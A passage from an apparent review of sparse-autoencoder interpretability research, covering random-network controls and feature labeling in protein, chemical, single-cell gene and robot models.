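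A high score near the input therefore means that somebody can predict from a short description when a feature will be active. That may be useful, for example to find out whether a model registers a particular name. But it doesn't show that training produced the feature, that the network has a concept broader than a word, or that later layers use the feature. Cho and colleagues tested the last of these by deleting single-token features, and found that many of them affect the model's output, at least in trained models. Across seven combinations of models and SAEs, the deletions significantly lowered the model's score for the token in 178 of 208 layers. In early layers they disrupted the layers that followed, while in late layers they changed the output directly.

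The random-network control gives mixed evidence for the distance view. Features near the input are often easy to read with little or no learning, as the view implies. But readability scores leave out most of what makes a trained layer interesting, so a researcher who compares only scores could find layer 24 of a random network as readable as layer 24 of a trained one.

### Measures that separate trained and random networks

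Other tests show a clear difference between SAEs on trained and untrained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find only what a random network contains. *SAEBench* compared SAEs on the trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs on the trained model did much better on most tests that use labeled data, especially one that checks whether a few features can detect a known concept. The SAEs on the untrained model scored higher on a test that removes the features linked to one concept and checks whether detectors for other concepts still work. *SAEBench* cautions that this result may be misleading, because the detectors were much less accurate on the untrained model to begin with.

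*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how strongly each feature going into a part of the network affects each feature coming out, and records the results in a table called the Jacobian. The table was always considerably sparser in trained networks than in matching random ones, so each feature depended strongly on fewer others. Two networks could therefore have equally good descriptions of individual features but differ in how the features combine. Automated interpretability scores don't measure this difference because they test each feature separately.

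The result may also be specific to language. Words are a ready-made set of sparse, meaningful units, and a random network can pass them on. Heap and colleagues point out that board games lack this advantage, because a useful concept such as a knight fork in chess need not appear as a rare item in the input. Earlier research on chess found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Researchers therefore have to run the control separately for each kind of input, such as images, molecules or joint angles, as some have done for proteins.

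### Random SAEs on trained networks

Heap and colleagues made the language model random and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the opposite, to find out how much SAEs need to learn. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, packed into 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features; one type recovered only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

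The researchers then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random feature directions (a frozen decoder). In the second, training could change the random directions only slightly (a soft-frozen decoder). In the third, the weights that determine when a feature is active stayed random (a frozen encoder). GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each of 200 features, then used it to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did. It was right 90% of the time for one type of ordinary SAE and 88% for its soft-frozen version.

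On tests of whether a single feature can detect a concept, ordinary SAEs averaged 0.72 and the handicapped ones 0.69. In an editing test, researchers try to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 on this test and the handicapped ones 0.73.

The close results on descriptions and editing came from the soft-frozen version, which was only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction at that limit is a mixture of 0.8 parts random and 0.6 parts learned. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a learned part of 0.6 is large enough to hold a lot of real structure. The fully frozen versions did worse on the measures that mattered. In one type of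 SAE, the ordinary version reproduced 85% of the variation in the layer's activity and the soft-frozen one 79%, but the two fully frozen ones reproduced only about 60%. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for their descriptions.

A decent score doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own features, because SAEs with partly random features can also score decently. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that new types of SAE should have to clearly beat these random baselines. They tested layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, all well away from the input. Random SAEs might score even better in the first layer, where many features only need to match a single word.

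## Proteins: can a database stand in for the senses?

Experiments on proteins can show whether annotations could replace perception, which experiments on text can't do because people can read all of the input. If names and databases are enough, researchers should be able to interpret a protein model's features by looking up the places where they activate.

### Sequences, models and labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists write each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter, so the sequence for insulin begins MALWMRLLPLLA. Residues far apart in the sequence can end up touching when the chain folds, which is one reason people can tell so little from reading the letters.

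A protein language model treats each residue as a token. ESM-2, a widely used model from Meta, learned from sequences alone. It was trained to predict hidden residues, about 15% of the total, from the rest (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). The smallest version, ESM-2-8M, has six layers and represents each residue as 320 numbers.

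The labels come from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts review by hand. Parsan, Yang and Yang call it the gold standard in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Some annotations mark a single residue that takes part in a chemical reaction. Others mark a domain, a section of a protein that has its own structure or function and can be hundreds of residues long.

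### How InterPLM matches features to labels

*InterPLM* matched features from every layer of ESM-2-8M to Swiss-Prot annotations. The procedure had five steps:

1. Run five million sequences through the model and record the activations after each layer.
2. Train 20 SAEs per layer, each with 10,240 features, and keep the one whose best features match Swiss-Prot most closely.
3. Run the chosen SAEs on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, and rescale each feature so that its highest activity is 1.
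4. Compare each feature with 433 biological concepts. Try five thresholds for counting the feature as active, and use the one that gives the best match.
5. Find matches on half of the proteins, and count only those that hold up on the other half.

The measure is the F1 score that Aparin and colleagues used for sound, except that R is the share of labeled domains in which the feature activates at least once, rather than the share of labeled residues. P is still the share of active residues that carry the label.

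For example, one feature activates on two residues in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test set, and nowhere else, so P is 1. (Tyrosine recombinases are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA.) These residues make up only 1.1% of the domains, so R is 0.011 and F1 is about 0.02 when counted by residue, whereas R and F1 are both 1 when counted by domain.

The change avoids penalising a feature for being more specific than its label, but it also makes a match less informative. Someone who knows only the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" can predict which proteins will activate the feature, but if they guessed that it would be active across the whole domain, they would be wrong on 99% of the residues.

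Step 5 is close to the test that the names view requires, since the labels have to work on proteins not used in the matching. However, the researchers split the proteins at random, so close relatives could end up in both halves. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping similar sequences together to prevent this. Some matches might not hold for unfamiliar protein families.

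### How many features have a match?

In the best layer, 2,548 of the 10,240 features (25%) had an F1 score above 0.5 for at least one concept, compared with at most 46 of the 320 original units in a layer (14%). The features matched up to 143 concepts, and the units up to 15. The number of concepts is better evidence that the SAEs helped than the number of matching features, although having 32 times as many features as units also gives more chances of a match.

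The *InterPLM* preprint also states that Swiss-Prot labels less than 20% of features across layers, which seems inconsistent with the 25% figure. Both could be true if the lower figure is an average over all six layers. The study later appeared in *Nature Methods*, and Bulloni and colleagues count 2,309 matching features, or 23%. By any of these figures, at least three quarters of the features had no match.

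An unmatched feature may be meaningless, or it may respond to something the database leaves out. Even an apparent mistake by a feature can turn out to be a missing label. One feature activates on a single residue in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly were labeled with the pattern, and InterPro, a resource that combines several databases, lists the pattern in that protein too. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether a standard search for similar sequences would also have found the missing label. The answer matters to biologists who hope to learn something new, but it matters less for readability, since the label fits the feature either way.

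### What a shuffled network can match

For a random-weights control, the researchers shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2-8M's weight matrices and bias vectors, then trained new SAEs and repeated the matching. No feature matched a biological concept, but hundreds each matched a single type of amino acid.

This looks like the opposite of what Heap and colleagues found for text, where trained and random networks got similar scores. But the random networks may be doing much the same thing in both cases, passing on the identity of each token. A feature that responds to one amino acid is like a feature that responds to the word "tasks", but the two tests treat such features differently. In the text experiment, a language model wrote each description after seeing what activated the feature, so a description of a single word could score well. Swiss-Prot's experts wrote their labels without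 looking at the network, and most of those labels don't correspond to any one amino acid.

Single-letter features have a hard time passing. Suppose a feature activates on every glycine (the letter G), and tyrosine recombinase domains contain 0.1% of all glycines. Every domain contains at least one glycine, so R is 1, but P is 0.001, which gives an F1 score of about 0.002. With R at 1, P must be at least one third for the F1 score to reach 0.5. For a feature to be that precise, the network usually has to use the surrounding residues to tell one glycine from another.

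The result counts against the search view, which predicted many apparent matches in a random network. The researchers looked for 433 familiar concepts and chose their SAEs by how well they matched those concepts, but found none of them in the shuffled model. The result doesn't show that proteins differ from text, because the two were tested differently. Most tests with labeled data also separated trained from untrained language models, as in *SAEBench*, and a language model could probably write accurate descriptions of the shuffled protein model's glycine features.

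### Larger models match more concepts

Parsan and colleagues used the same kind of matching to compare ESM-2-8M with a version with 3 billion parameters. They trained two types of SAE, each with 20,480 features, on each model. The ranges below cover both types.

| | 8 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a matching feature, out of 476 | 72–95 | 233 |
| Domains among them, out of 256 | 50–72 | 193–195 |
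| Short motifs among them, out of 37 | 2–3 | 5–6 |
| Matching pairs of a feature and a concept | 287–844 | 2,461–2,677 |

Larger image models were no easier to read, but a larger protein model has many more Swiss-Prot matches, probably in part because it has learned more biology. A model that can't detect a domain can't have a feature for it, so Swiss-Prot matching partly measures how much a model has learned.

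The table also shows that a biologist looking for a particular domain has a good chance of finding a feature for it, while someone who starts with a feature will usually find no label. In the larger model, 49% of concepts had a matching feature, but the 2,677 pairs can involve at most 13% of the 20,480 features.

Features without labels can still matter to a model's predictions. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, studied Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together and how tightly they bind. They looked for the features that best predicted Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength. Most of the top ten activated on the small molecule, for which few annotations exist, so the researchers couldn't say what those features represented. Labels for short protein motifs are scarce too. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns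 from Protein Language Model*, a leading motif database had only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying each motif takes slow laboratory work.

Another response is to use biological concepts while training the SAE. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) do this in ProtSAE because features from ordinary SAEs often mix several concepts. This may make the features easier to label, but a match between a feature and a biological concept is then weaker evidence that the model had organised its activity that way on its own.

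### Descriptions written by language models

*InterPLM* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features that Swiss-Prot doesn't label. For each of 1,200 features, Claude received a table of proteins that activated the feature to different degrees, including some that didn't activate it at all. The table gave each protein's Swiss-Prot record and listed the residues where the feature was most active. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest activity in other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.72.

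When Claude made the predictions, it also had each protein's Swiss-Prot record, which includes the protein's name, family and function. If the description mentions Nudix enzymes and the record contains "Nudix hydrolase", Claude can predict high activity by matching the words. For a Nudix feature, the correlation was 0.98. The test therefore shows that the database's vocabulary fits many features, but not that Claude can read a protein sequence. The test also doesn't measure where in the protein the feature activates.

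Still, the descriptions went well beyond the original matches. How well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept correlated only weakly (0.11) with how accurate its description was. Claude could use the free text in the records, which the matching procedure ignored. One description identified a structural pattern, the hexapeptide beta helix, that has no Swiss-Prot annotation. Predictions from that description were less accurate, possibly because the pattern occurs in proteins with very different functions.

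Onkar Gujral, Bonnie Berger and colleagues at MIT also used Claude, which annotated features with protein names, families and pathways, according to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. MIT News reports that the features most often encoded protein families and certain functions. These results may depend partly on the vocabulary Claude was working with.

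The largest set of descriptions is for ESMC, a family of protein models that the research organisation Biohub released in 2026. An SAE on layer 60 of the largest model has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each residue. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a system of GPT-5 agents described every feature. The descriptions fall into 14 categories, with 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic functions.

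As with OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2's units, a description for every feature doesn't mean that every feature is readable. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, an overview for users, calls the descriptions "agent-generated" but gives no accuracy scores for them. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (2025) develops a validation procedure because it is hard to identify at scale which features are reliable enough for annotation.

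Hu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used ESMC's features to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier got 79% right, compared with 57% for one based on three-letter fragments of the sequence and 80% for a standard search for similar proteins. But the classifier used only the features' activity, so its accuracy didn't depend on whether GPT-5 had described them correctly.

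The researchers also identified the features that best distinguished each broad type of enzyme, and the features' descriptions made chemical sense. Hydrolases are enzymes that use water to break bonds, and their top feature, according to its description, detects an arrangement of residues that many of them use to do this. This check is weak because it covers only a few of the 16,384 features. By the researchers' measure, knowing whether the top hydrolase feature is active removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The enzyme classes also came from Swiss-Prot.

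### Checks from outside the database

Laboratory experiments offer a more independent check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* started with features that matched annotations such as "ATP binding site". The researchers then changed single amino acids in the sequence and counted the residues at which a labeled feature became less active than normal. The higher the count, the more function the protein had lost in laboratory measurements, which weren't used to choose the features. This suggests that the labeled features track something important to protein function. It doesn't confirm each label, because a feature that responded to any important residue could show the same pattern.

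Researchers can also alter a feature and see whether the model behaves as the label implies. *InterPLM* tried this with features that activate on every third residue in collagen, where glycine repeats at that interval. Strengthening these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening features for glycine in general affected only the altered position. The researchers chose this example because the result was easy to check, but few biological concepts are that simple.

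A good match doesn't guarantee this kind of control. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) found features that closely matched properties of antibodies but didn't reliably change what the model generated. A different type of SAE gave them better control, but its features had more complicated activity and were harder to interpret. In protein models, as in language models, a feature can therefore be easy to interpret from its inputs without having a predictable effect on the output.

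### Labels based on shape

Setlur and colleagues used geometry instead of names. From protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, they described the surroundings of each residue with 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends and how many other residues are nearby. A few of the numbers describe the mix of amino acids. For each feature in three layers of ESM-2-8M, they trained a program to predict from these numbers where the feature is active. They also tested InterPro labels on individual residues.

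| | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that InterPro labels predict better than chance | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| Features that geometry predicts better than chance | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Of those in the row above, features that geometry predicts fairly well | 5% | 18% | 8% |

Geometry predicts nearly every feature better than chance, as the second row shows, but it predicts only a minority of them well. Beating chance is easy here because a typical feature is active on about 1% of residues, so random guesses score about 0.01 on the researchers' measure, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The third row counts the features that score above 0.3.

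Layer 2 has the lowest figure in every row, although under the distance view it should be the easiest of the three to read. Neither set of labels includes single amino acids, however, and early layers may have many simple features of that kind.

Geometry is most useful for separating features that share a label. Four features in layer 4 all matched the same domain label, but each was active in a different part of the domain. Two of them were active in the same group of helices, one at the ends and the other in the middle. A label such as "tyrosine recombinase domain" leaves out these differences.

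Geometric labels can also be used for proteins that databases don't describe. The researchers applied their programs to 50,000 families of proteins known only from genetic material in environmental samples. In 5% to 16% of the families, depending on the layer, geometry predicted the activity of at least one feature well. The researchers acknowledge that this may be circular, because AlphaFold's shapes are themselves predicted from sequences, and they also tested a small number of shapes measured in experiments. But a program that combines 44 measurements can predict a feature's activity without giving a person any idea of what the feature responds to.

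### Seeing the folded protein

A structure viewer renders a protein by drawing its folded chain and colouring each residue according to how active a feature is there. The websites for *InterPLM* and ESMC both do this, and Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) released a viewer for the features in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. Suppose a feature activates on residues 40 and 180. In the sequence, 139 other letters separate them, but in the viewer they may be side by side, joined by a chemical bond.

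Pictures can reveal things that a label misses. Swiss-Prot matching gave three *InterPLM* features the same label, for a barrel-shaped part of a particular family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The structures that activated each feature most strongly showed that only the first was specific to those receptors, while the other two responded to barrels in general. The perception view predicts this kind of help, since anyone can see that two shapes are both barrels, though it takes a biologist to say which barrels belong to which proteins.

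Viewers still leave a lot of work for experts. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, says that working out what features mean depends heavily on experts' manual analysis. The published pictures are selected examples, so they don't show how much viewers help with a typical feature. Researchers could measure this with a prediction experiment like Borowski and colleagues'. One group would see the activity on folded proteins, and the other would see it on sequences of letters, with a list of which residues touch.

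Some parts of proteins have no stable shape. Bulloni and colleagues say that these disordered regions make up about a quarter of all residues and occur in 58% of human proteins. Viewing software still has to draw them somewhere, so two residues that look close on the screen may not be close in the cell. GPT-5 put 1,431 of ESMC's features in the category for disorder. A picture of the folded protein is little help in interpreting those features, so researchers have to rely on the sequence, annotations or experiments.

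## Molecules and gene expression: what labels miss

Most features in protein models match nothing in Swiss-Prot, which makes it hard to judge how much a label would explain. Features are easier to label in models of small molecules and gene activity. Software can find every ester or carboxylic acid in a molecule without an expert's help, and in Geneformer, a model of gene activity, about half the features match an entry in a biological database. In both fields, researchers have also tested what some of the labeled features do.

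### One molecule, two spellings

SMILES, the notation in which aspirin has more than one spelling, turns a molecule into a line of text. A program starts at any atom, follows the bonds, and writes down each atom it reaches. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Hydrogen atoms usually go unwritten. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, has two carbons and two oxygens, and both of these strings describe it:

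| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from a carbon | `C` | `C` | `(` | `=` | `O` | `)` | `O` |
| Starting from an oxygen | `O` | `C` | `(` | `C` | `)` | `=` | `O` |

The two strings contain the same seven characters in a different order. The carbon with no oxygen next to it comes first in one string and fourth in the other, although the molecule is the same. Software can avoid this ambiguity by always choosing one standard spelling, called the canonical one. Developers often train models only on canonical strings.

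### Position first, chemistry later

MolFormer is a 12-layer model trained to predict hidden characters in roughly 100 million canonical strings. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 3,072 features on five of its layers. In the early layers, many features track position, becoming steadily more or less active along the string. One feature in layer 1 activates on the letter C, more strongly towards the end of the string. Such features are rarer in later layers.

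The researchers also compared features with about 5,000 chemical patterns. Across the layers, features for single atoms gave way to features for atoms in a particular chemical setting, which stood out in layers 6 and 9. For example, MolFormer seems to represent carboxylic acids and amides with combinations of three features, rather than a separate feature for each group. The first is for carbon double-bonded to oxygen, the second for carbon bonded to nitrogen, and the third for carbon single-bonded to oxygen. The first two activate together on an amide, and the first and third on a carboxylic acid. Someone who looked only for a "carboxylic acid" feature would miss this arrangement.

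Kenneth and colleagues expected features for whole groups of atoms to become more common in later layers, but found no clear trend. They suggest that the model may learn patterns in the notation instead of some chemical structures. Their counting rule may also be part of the reason, because it credited a feature with a group only if the feature activated on every atom in it. A feature that recognised a complete group but activated only on its last atom would count as a feature for an atom in context. *InterPLM*, by contrast, credited a protein feature with a domain if it activated there even once.

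### When a correct spelling does more damage than a mistake

A model that represents the molecule rather than the string should respond much the same way to every valid string for that molecule. Kenneth and colleagues tested this with about 100,000 pairs of canonical and rewritten strings. They also made about 300,000 pairs in which the second string contained an error, such as an unclosed ring or an atom with too many bonds. They recorded each feature's highest activity on each string, then compared these values within each pair.

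Writing the same molecule a different way generally changed the features more than introducing an error did. Acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, shows why. Adding one character gives `C=C(=O)O`, which is impossible because one carbon has five bonds and carbon can form only four, but the original characters keep their order. The valid spelling `OC(C)=O` rearranges them. The errors that changed the features most were those that broke the string's grammar, such as deleting everything inside a pair of parentheses.

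To test whether the position features were responsible, the researchers took 21,545 pairs of equal length and copied the activity of these features from the canonical string into the rewritten one. Copying in layer 1 alone increased the disturbance in layer 3. Copying in layers 1 and 3 greatly reduced the number of other features that changed in layers 9 and 12, and adding layer 6 left almost none. The early position features therefore affect later layers. But a position feature that activates only on C also carries information about where the carbons are, so the copying may have restored more than position.

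MolFormer's early features are simple, as the distance view holds. For example, "more active on C towards the end of the string" predicts one feature's activity well. But this describes the notation used to write molecules, and a chemist who wanted to know how the model represents acids would have to look several layers later.

How much of the notation reaches the first layer depends on engineers' choices. MolFormer was trained only on canonical strings, and Kenneth and colleagues suggest adding other spellings to the training data. Kang, Pyeon and Jung (2026), in *SAT*, instead build the model's input from the molecule's network of atoms and bonds. All the spellings they tested produced identical inputs, so switching between them wouldn't change even the first layer's output in such a model.

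### What a random network reads from the notation

Testing probes on models with random weights helps to separate the effects of the notation from what a model has learned. Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, trained probes to detect 78 chemical structures in eight trained models, including MolFormer, and six with random weights. The probes detected rings well from the first layer of the random networks. For aromatic rings, such as the one in aspirin, this is probably because canonical SMILES writes their atoms in lower case, so a probe can detect the ring by distinguishing `c` from `C`, even if the model has learned no chemistry.

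Most other structures became easier to detect after training, particularly in the upper layers. Detection of carboxylic acids, amides and ketones improved in every trained model. No single letter represents any of these groups, so a network has to combine several characters to recognise them. Training made a few structures harder to detect, including the aromatic rings furan and thiophene. "Aromatic ring" can therefore accurately label activity in an early layer even if the network has learned nothing.

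### Features that survive rewriting

*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) seems to contradict the MolFormer results. It studies a smaller, six-layer model that writes molecules one character at a time. Varadi, Marosi and Antal also compared canonical and rewritten strings, but found that the early features stayed largely the same and the late ones changed. With SAEs of 4,096 features, the overlap between the sets of active features was 0.98 in layer 0 and 0.33 in layer 5, where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that early layers recognise atoms, bonds and immediate neighbours whatever order the atoms are written in.

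The overlap in layer 0 may come from shared characters rather than chemistry. The two spellings of acetic acid contain the same characters, so a feature that responds to the letter O will be active on both. Such a feature doesn't depend on the order of the characters, but it may still depend only on the letter. Layer 0 may pass on the characters, with features for position and context forming in later layers. The overlap was lower in layer 1, at 0.82. Deeper layers of this model must also depend on the spelling, because at each character the model has seen only what came before.

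Varadi and colleagues also show that labeling components by what they respond to can miss more important ones. When the model closes a ring, it has to repeat the digit that opened it. Each attention layer has several parts called heads, and the researchers looked for heads that pick out the opening digit. One head in layer 2 directed 31% of its attention there, so "finds the opening digit" is a fair label. With that head removed, 80% of the molecules the model wrote were valid, compared with 90% when the researchers removed a random head. A head in layer 1 directed only 3% of its attention to the opening digit, but removing it cut the share of valid molecules to 25%.

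A label can also correctly describe a feature's effect on the model's output. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) studies SMI-TED, a model that compresses each molecule into a single list of 768 numbers and can turn the list back into a string. One SAE feature picked out nitrate groups perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, while the best single unit scored 0.06. In one published example, switching off a feature for carbonyl groups (carbon double-bonded to oxygen) produced a molecule with the same core but a short carbon chain in place of the carbonyl. This is good evidence that the feature carries the information its label describes, though the researchers show such edits for only a few features.

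Another of SMI-TED's features activated on three compounds, all reported to act on opioid receptors. Two are close relatives, but the third has a rather different structure. The largest structure they share also occurs in 247 other molecules, so it can't explain the feature. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model has learned something related to the compounds' effect on the body. Three compounds are weak evidence when there are thousands of features to search, but the case shows the kind of property that a list of chemical groups would leave out. Software can label structures in any number of molecules, but finding out whether a compound acts on opioid receptors takes laboratory work.

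Even when a label fits both the feature and the task, the feature may matter little to the predictions. Kenneth and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MolFormer's features to predict which molecules cause genetic mutations. Its top feature activates on nitrogen bonded to nitrogen, which is common in such molecules. Across their prediction tasks, however, removing the top three features made no significant difference to performance, which dropped only when they removed 512 or more.

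### Matching features to gene databases

Every cell in a person's body has nearly the same genes, but different cells use different ones. Researchers can measure this by counting the RNA copies of each gene in a single cell. As with joint angles, every number has a name, but people can't perceive what the numbers describe together. Geneformer and scGPT are similar models that each learned from about 30 million cells. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity, and scGPT receives the genes with their activity levels.

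In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on all 18 layers of Geneformer and all 12 of scGPT, producing an atlas of about 107,000 features. To label each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and checked them against five databases of biological processes, protein interactions and gene regulation. A feature counted as annotated if its list contained significantly more genes from at least one database entry than expected by chance.

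Suppose a database lists 200 of 20,000 genes under "cell division". A random list of 20 genes would contain 0.2 of them on average, and the chance of four or more is about 4 in 100,000. Four genes could be enough for a match, even if the other 16 have nothing to do with cell division. This standard is looser than the F1 scores used for proteins, and it doesn't test whether the label predicts how active the feature will be in a new cell.

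In Geneformer, the share of annotated features fell from 59% at layer 0 to 45% at layer 8, rose to 56% at layer 11, then fell to 47% in the last layer. Kendiukhov calls the profile U-shaped and suggests that early layers represent molecular machinery, middle layers carry out more abstract computation, and later layers represent broader cell programs. In scGPT, the share stayed between 29% and 34% across layers, with no strong pattern.

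The distance view predicts the fall over the first half of Geneformer but not the recovery. As with text, the profile depends on more than the number of layers. The high rate at layer 0 may also be due in large part to the names of the inputs. A gene has many database entries before the network processes it, while a letter C in a SMILES string has none. One layer 0 feature is most active on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division. A feature that only grouped such genes would get a good label.

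The gap in annotation rates between Geneformer and scGPT could come from the models, the cells, or the way each model represents gene activity. Kendiukhov trained Geneformer's SAEs on 2,000 cells from one laboratory cell line, and scGPT's on 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells.

### Switching genes down

Genes that are active together don't necessarily control one another. Suppose genes A and B both become active when a third gene, C, does. A model can then predict B from A quite well, but switching A off won't change B. To find out whether Geneformer's features capture control or only joint activity, Kendiukhov used an experiment in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time with a technique called CRISPRi. The test focused on transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes, called their targets.

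1. Run Geneformer on 20 cells for each turned-down gene, and record the features in layer 11.
2. Find the features whose activity differs clearly from their activity in untreated cells.
3. For each transcription factor, check whether the top genes of those features include more of its known targets than chance would produce. The targets come from TRRUST, a database of regulatory relationships.

Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors tested (6%) produced changes that matched their known targets, and Kendiukhov had set 30% as the mark for success. If each of the 48 tests had a 5% chance of passing by accident, two or three would pass even if the features contained no information about targets.

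Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes work together, but very little about which genes control which. On this reading, the features respond to the overall change in the cell rather than to the particular genes that the transcription factor controls. The failure could have come from the SAEs, which had been trained on only one type of cell, so Kendiukhov trained new ones on a mixture of tissues. With the new SAEs, 5 of the 48 factors passed, and none of them was among the original three. Because more varied training data made so little difference, Kendiukhov attributes the failure to Geneformer.

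### Could the test have missed something?

Geneformer may have learned more about regulation than this test can detect. TRRUST lists only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, so a feature that responds to a true but unlisted target counts as a failure. On average, only about 2.5 features responded to each turned-down gene, and with 20 top genes per feature, the known targets had to appear among about 50 genes. Twenty cells is also a small sample for such noisy measurements.

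The second set of SAEs doesn't rule out these problems, because it was trained on different cells but used the same SAE design, treated cells and list of targets. A transcription factor may also control different genes in different tissues, and training an SAE on kidney cells doesn't make the treated cells behave like kidney cells. Running the same test on the raw measurements would be a useful check. If the genes whose activity changed match the TRRUST targets for only a few factors, the data limit how well any model could do on this test.

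Evidence from another part of the model makes Kendiukhov's reading more plausible. Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested whether Geneformer's attention between two genes predicts that turning one down will change the other. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, attention scored 0.70, the same as a plain correlation between the genes' activity. Predicting that the most variable genes would change, whichever gene was turned down, scored 0.88. Adding attention to simple statistics about each gene didn't improve the predictions. The test covered about 560,000 pairs of genes, so a small sample can't explain the lack of improvement.

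Kendiukhov also removed the 50 attention heads that best matched TRRUST, with no significant effect on the predictions. Removing 20 random heads hurt the predictions slightly more. The results varied between cell types. In retinal cells, attention clearly beat correlation, but the simple statistics did better still. These tests measure which genes change after an intervention, directly or indirectly, so they don't establish how much the model has learned about direct control.

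Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, contrast findings like these with the successes in protein models, and point out that interpretability is about the model, not the world. The difference matters for database labels, since an entry in TRRUST can be true of cells even if Geneformer doesn't use the relationship, and a feature can match the entry because the genes are active together.

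### Properties that no gene database lists

For single-cell models, a high annotation rate is weak evidence for the names view. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, compared trained SAE features with random directions in a model's activity. In two of the databases that Kendiukhov used, the random directions matched entries at least as often as the trained features did. When the researchers trained an SAE twice, fewer than 5% of its features reappeared. Many lists of genes will match something in databases as broad as these, so the share of annotated features can't show how well an SAE has divided up the layer.

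The databases also have no entry for some of what these models represent. Zhang and colleagues trained their own six-layer models to predict the activity of hidden genes, then looked for a simple formula that would reproduce the predictions. One fixed number per gene and three numbers per cell accounted for 80% of the variation in the predictions beyond each dataset's averages. The most important of the three numbers mainly reflected how many genes were detected in the cell, which depends partly on biology and partly on how thoroughly the laboratory measured the cell. A feature that tracked this number could easily be given a label such as "ribosome", because the recorded activity of ribosomal genes varies with measurement quality.

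A simple probe could read the three numbers from every layer, with an accuracy (R²) of 0.87 in layer 5. The researchers then swapped the part of the activity that the probe used between two cells. If the model used that activity to make its predictions, the predictions for each cell should have moved towards those for the other. The swap transferred only 0.23% of the difference between the two cells' predictions, less than swapping three random directions did. The label "cell state" therefore accurately described activity that had almost no effect on the output.

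## Robots: joint states and motor commands

Like gene counts, a robot's joint readings are named numbers, and one reading means little without the rest. The network's output is also a list of numbers, which makes it harder to interpret, but people can watch what the robot does. A video turns thousands of joint readings into a movement that most people recognise immediately, so robots are a good test of how far a rendering can replace perceiving the input itself.

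### From camera images to motor commands

Most of the recent studies are on vision-language-action models (VLAs). These robot policies take in camera images, an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket" and often the robot's proprioceptive state, and output movements. Developers usually take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, this model also produces the movements. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each standing for one of 256 steps on a scale. In other VLAs, the model serves as a backbone, and a separate network, the action expert, turns the backbone's activity into movements.

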